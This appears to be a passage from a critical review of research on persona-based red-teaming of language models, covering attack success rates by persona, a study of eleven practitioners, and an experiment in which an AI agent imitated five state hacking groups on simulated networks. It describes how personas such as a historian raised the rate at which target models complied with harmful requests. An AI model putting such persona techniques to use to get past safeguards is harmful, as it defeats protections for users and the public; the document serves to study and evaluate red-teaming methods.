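The 2026 evaluation again used GPT-4o as rewriter and judge, but it tested six target models from three companies. Its results for GPT-4o as a target are identical to those from 2025, so the new evidence comes from the other five models. Results differ greatly among the six, which the averages don't show.

| Target | No persona | Historian | Generated experts | Mother | Yoga instructor |
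|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

For the four GPT and Qwen models, the historian persona doubled the average success rate, from about 0.14 to 0.28. For the two Gemini models, the rate rose only from 0.185 to 0.215. Generated experts were no better than the baseline on Gemini 2.5 Flash but were the best condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A persona that works well against one company's model may therefore add little against another's.

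The fixed personas of ordinary users fell below the baseline on average. The mother and the yoga instructor never beat it on the three smaller models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the few small gains were on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. If anything, this pattern contradicts the researchers' explanation for the low average, which is that such personas work on smaller models but less well on more robust ones.

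A red team may still have reason to include ordinary users. The seed prompts were harmful requests, so the software had the yoga instructor ask for things that few yoga instructors want. A profile like the elderly customer's leads to innocent questions about savings, where the failure would be a bad answer. An experiment that counts only responses to harmful requests can't measure the value of such a test.

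All six targets date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released newer models. The gains may not carry over to them, given the difference between the Gemini models and the others. Both papers also come from largely the same research team.

### GPT-4o as judge

Every success in these results is a reply that GPT-4o labelled unsafe. If it wrongly labelled one harmless reply in ten as unsafe, attacks that never worked would appear to have a success rate of 0.10, close to GPT-4o's baseline of 0.11. The conditions could still be compared if these mistakes affected them all equally. But a persona's style might affect the labels and bias the comparison. For example, GPT-4o might treat a lurid historical story as more harmful than a plain answer with the same information.

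Deng and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may do poorly on subjective questions, such as bias against marginalized communities, and suggest having people label the replies. They also say they did not design the software to reproduce the strategies real people with these backgrounds would use. A high success rate therefore shows that a persona was useful for generating attacks, but not whether it resembled a real person.

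### Eleven practitioners use the software

The 2026 researchers then observed 11 industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team AI systems. Each one went through the same sequence:

| Session | Approximate length | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10 minutes | Rewrote three seed prompts by hand |
| Categories | 10 minutes | Chose risk categories and attack styles for the software to apply |
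| Personas | 30 minutes | Wrote personas, had the software rewrite prompts, then edited the results |

All the participants were surprised by prompts that the software wrote from their own personas, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. One participant wrote about being a product designer. The software turned this into a frustrated designer who wanted a speech belittling the needs of disabled people, and the target model complied. Several participants said the software's suggestions helped when they kept returning to the same ideas, even if they didn't follow them.

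These remarks are relevant to Ladino's claim because they come from professionals who noticed that they were repeating themselves. But it was the software that turned the personas into unexpected attacks. The participants hadn't thought of those attacks even though they had written the profiles, so the study gives little reason to expect the same benefit when a tester fills in a profile and acts it out unaided.

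The order of the sessions makes other comparisons unreliable. By the time participants reached the persona session, they had practised on the manual task and seen examples of attack styles, some of which they said inspired them. They may also have been tired. The persona session also differed from the others because it lasted three times as long as either of them and included AI suggestions as well as personas. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of personas from the effect of practice, and call for a larger experiment that varies the order or gives different methods to different people.

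### Writing as "I" or as someone else

Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, mentioning hobbies, where they grew up or their professional community, much as the researchers had done for the ordinary users. Personas written in the third person had more skills and expertise. One was a spy named Jake who knew three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow.

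Participants were more reluctant to ask for harmful content when writing in the first person. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The researchers suggest that writing about someone else could protect red-teamers from distress and help them test harmful subjects more thoroughly.

This is a reason to prefer Ladino's wording, "this attacker", to the CIA's first-person questions when the subject is disturbing. The evidence is limited because the participants chose both the wording and the character. If they held back because they were writing about themselves, an invented criminal who says "I" might not have the same effect. The researchers also warn that invented people, though they provide distance, may behave less like real users.

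### Editing more and writing fewer personas

The researchers counted how often each participant edited a prompt after the software had rewritten it for a persona. Participants who made more edits had more successful attacks (*r* = .79, 95% CI [.35, .94]), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (*r* = −.68, 95% CI [−.91, −.14]). The researchers conclude that refining prompts appears more productive than writing more personas, and treat this as a hypothesis for later work.

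The correlations could arise in several ways even if neither editing nor the number of personas affected success:

- Participants had about 30 minutes, so time spent on a new persona was time they couldn't spend editing. The two correlations may describe the same trade-off.
- Early results may have influenced behaviour. Someone whose prompt nearly worked had a reason to keep editing it, while someone who was getting nowhere had a reason to try another persona.
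- More skilled participants may have edited more and also chosen better attacks.
- Each edited prompt was another chance to succeed. If every attempt had the same chance, people who made more attempts would still have more successes.

The last problem is that the researchers counted successes without dividing by attempts. One participant wrote four personas, made nine further edits and had four successful attacks. This participant had more successes than someone with one success in two edits, but a lower success rate.

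The sample of 11 people also leaves a lot of room for error. The researchers recruited participants through their own network and reported only the relationship that was robust in their data, which makes an exaggerated result more likely. They also say that the participant who wrote the most personas had no successful attacks, but elsewhere describe the same person editing a prompt and getting past the model's refusals. The two passages may count successes differently. In a sample this small, changing one person's total could noticeably alter a correlation.

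Limiting each tester to one persona on the basis of the correlations could raise the number of successful attacks but reduce coverage, because nine refinements of one attack may all expose the same fault. The participants' totals don't show how many different faults they found.

### One model with five attacker profiles

Software can also play an attacker from beginning to end. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five known hacking groups to see whether it would behave like five different attackers. Three of the groups are linked to Russian intelligence (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one to the Chinese state (APT41) and one to North Korea (Lazarus). The researchers based the profiles on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers use.

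The agent attacked two simulated networks while another AI agent defended them. One network resembled a company's, and the other belonged to a military exercise and had stronger internal barriers. Each profile faced two defending models on each network, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

All 20 runs began with the same three techniques, regardless of the profile. Behaviour specific to a group appeared only in later stages, which the agents reached only on the company network. In eight of the ten runs on that network, the agents also ended up using the same tactic, which none of their profiles mentioned.

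Even so, many of the techniques on the company network fit the assigned groups. The table gives precision, the share of observed techniques that also appear in a group's documented profile.

| Assigned group | Techniques observed | Techniques in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
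| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues consider this close enough for investigators to mistake the agent for the real groups. But high precision doesn't show that the profile shaped the agent's behaviour, because the groups share techniques. Suppose all five profiles contained the same 20 techniques, and an agent that ignored its instructions used those 20 and ten others. Its precision would be 67 percent against every profile. To show that a profile affected the behaviour, researchers would have to compare each run with the other groups' profiles and with a run by an agent that received no profile.

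Another measure, recall, is the share of a group's documented techniques that the agent actually used, excluding those that the simulated network made impossible. Balassone and colleagues report recall of 4 to 34 percent overall and 4 to 8 percent on the military network, where the defences usually stopped the agent early. An agent can therefore choose mostly techniques its group is known for and still reproduce little of the group's behaviour. This helps explain how the researchers can call the imitation convincing and also say it bears little resemblance to the assigned profiles.

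The agent also neglected traits that a red team would list under a persona's constraints. APT29 has a reputation for extreme stealth, but none of the runs showed traditional methods of avoiding detection. A more explicit profile might help, and the researchers plan to try prompts that emphasize stealth. A team that uses an AI agent to play a cautious attacker should check the log to see whether the agent tried to avoid detection.

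The shared opening matters most when the target has good defences. If a chatbot refuses at the start, five AI personas may run almost the same test five times, because they never reach the stage where they would differ. Using different models might add more variety, as it seemed to do in the contests run by Jain and colleagues.

The hacking experiment used only one attacking model and mostly one set of supporting software, so the uniformity may come from that combination. In a preliminary check with other software, Balassone and colleagues reproduced distinctive behaviour for two of the five profiles. Each combination of profile, network and defender was also run only once, so it is hard to distinguish differences between profiles from variation between runs.

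Attackers that word their prompts differently may not behave differently. In PersonaTeaming, generated expert personas made prompts more varied, as measured by the words used, while the hacking agents converged on similar techniques. A red team that wants several distinct attackers should compare their actions as well as their wording.

### The empathy map

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an empathy map, because none compared testers who had filled in what an attacker thinks, feels, says and does with testers who had only a short description. The SEI's teams described attackers by motivation, goals, skills and misuse cases. PersonaTeaming's ready-made personas combined a biography with traits and skills, and the 11 practitioners wrote theirs without a template.

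Many of the practitioners wanted the software to work out the motives their personas lacked, so that a journalist, for example, would try to expose wrongdoing or protect a source instead of just rewording the prompt. Ladino's map includes a motive under "feels", which would supply this directly. But the benefit would then come from knowing the motive, and a tester might do just as well reading it in an ordinary paragraph.
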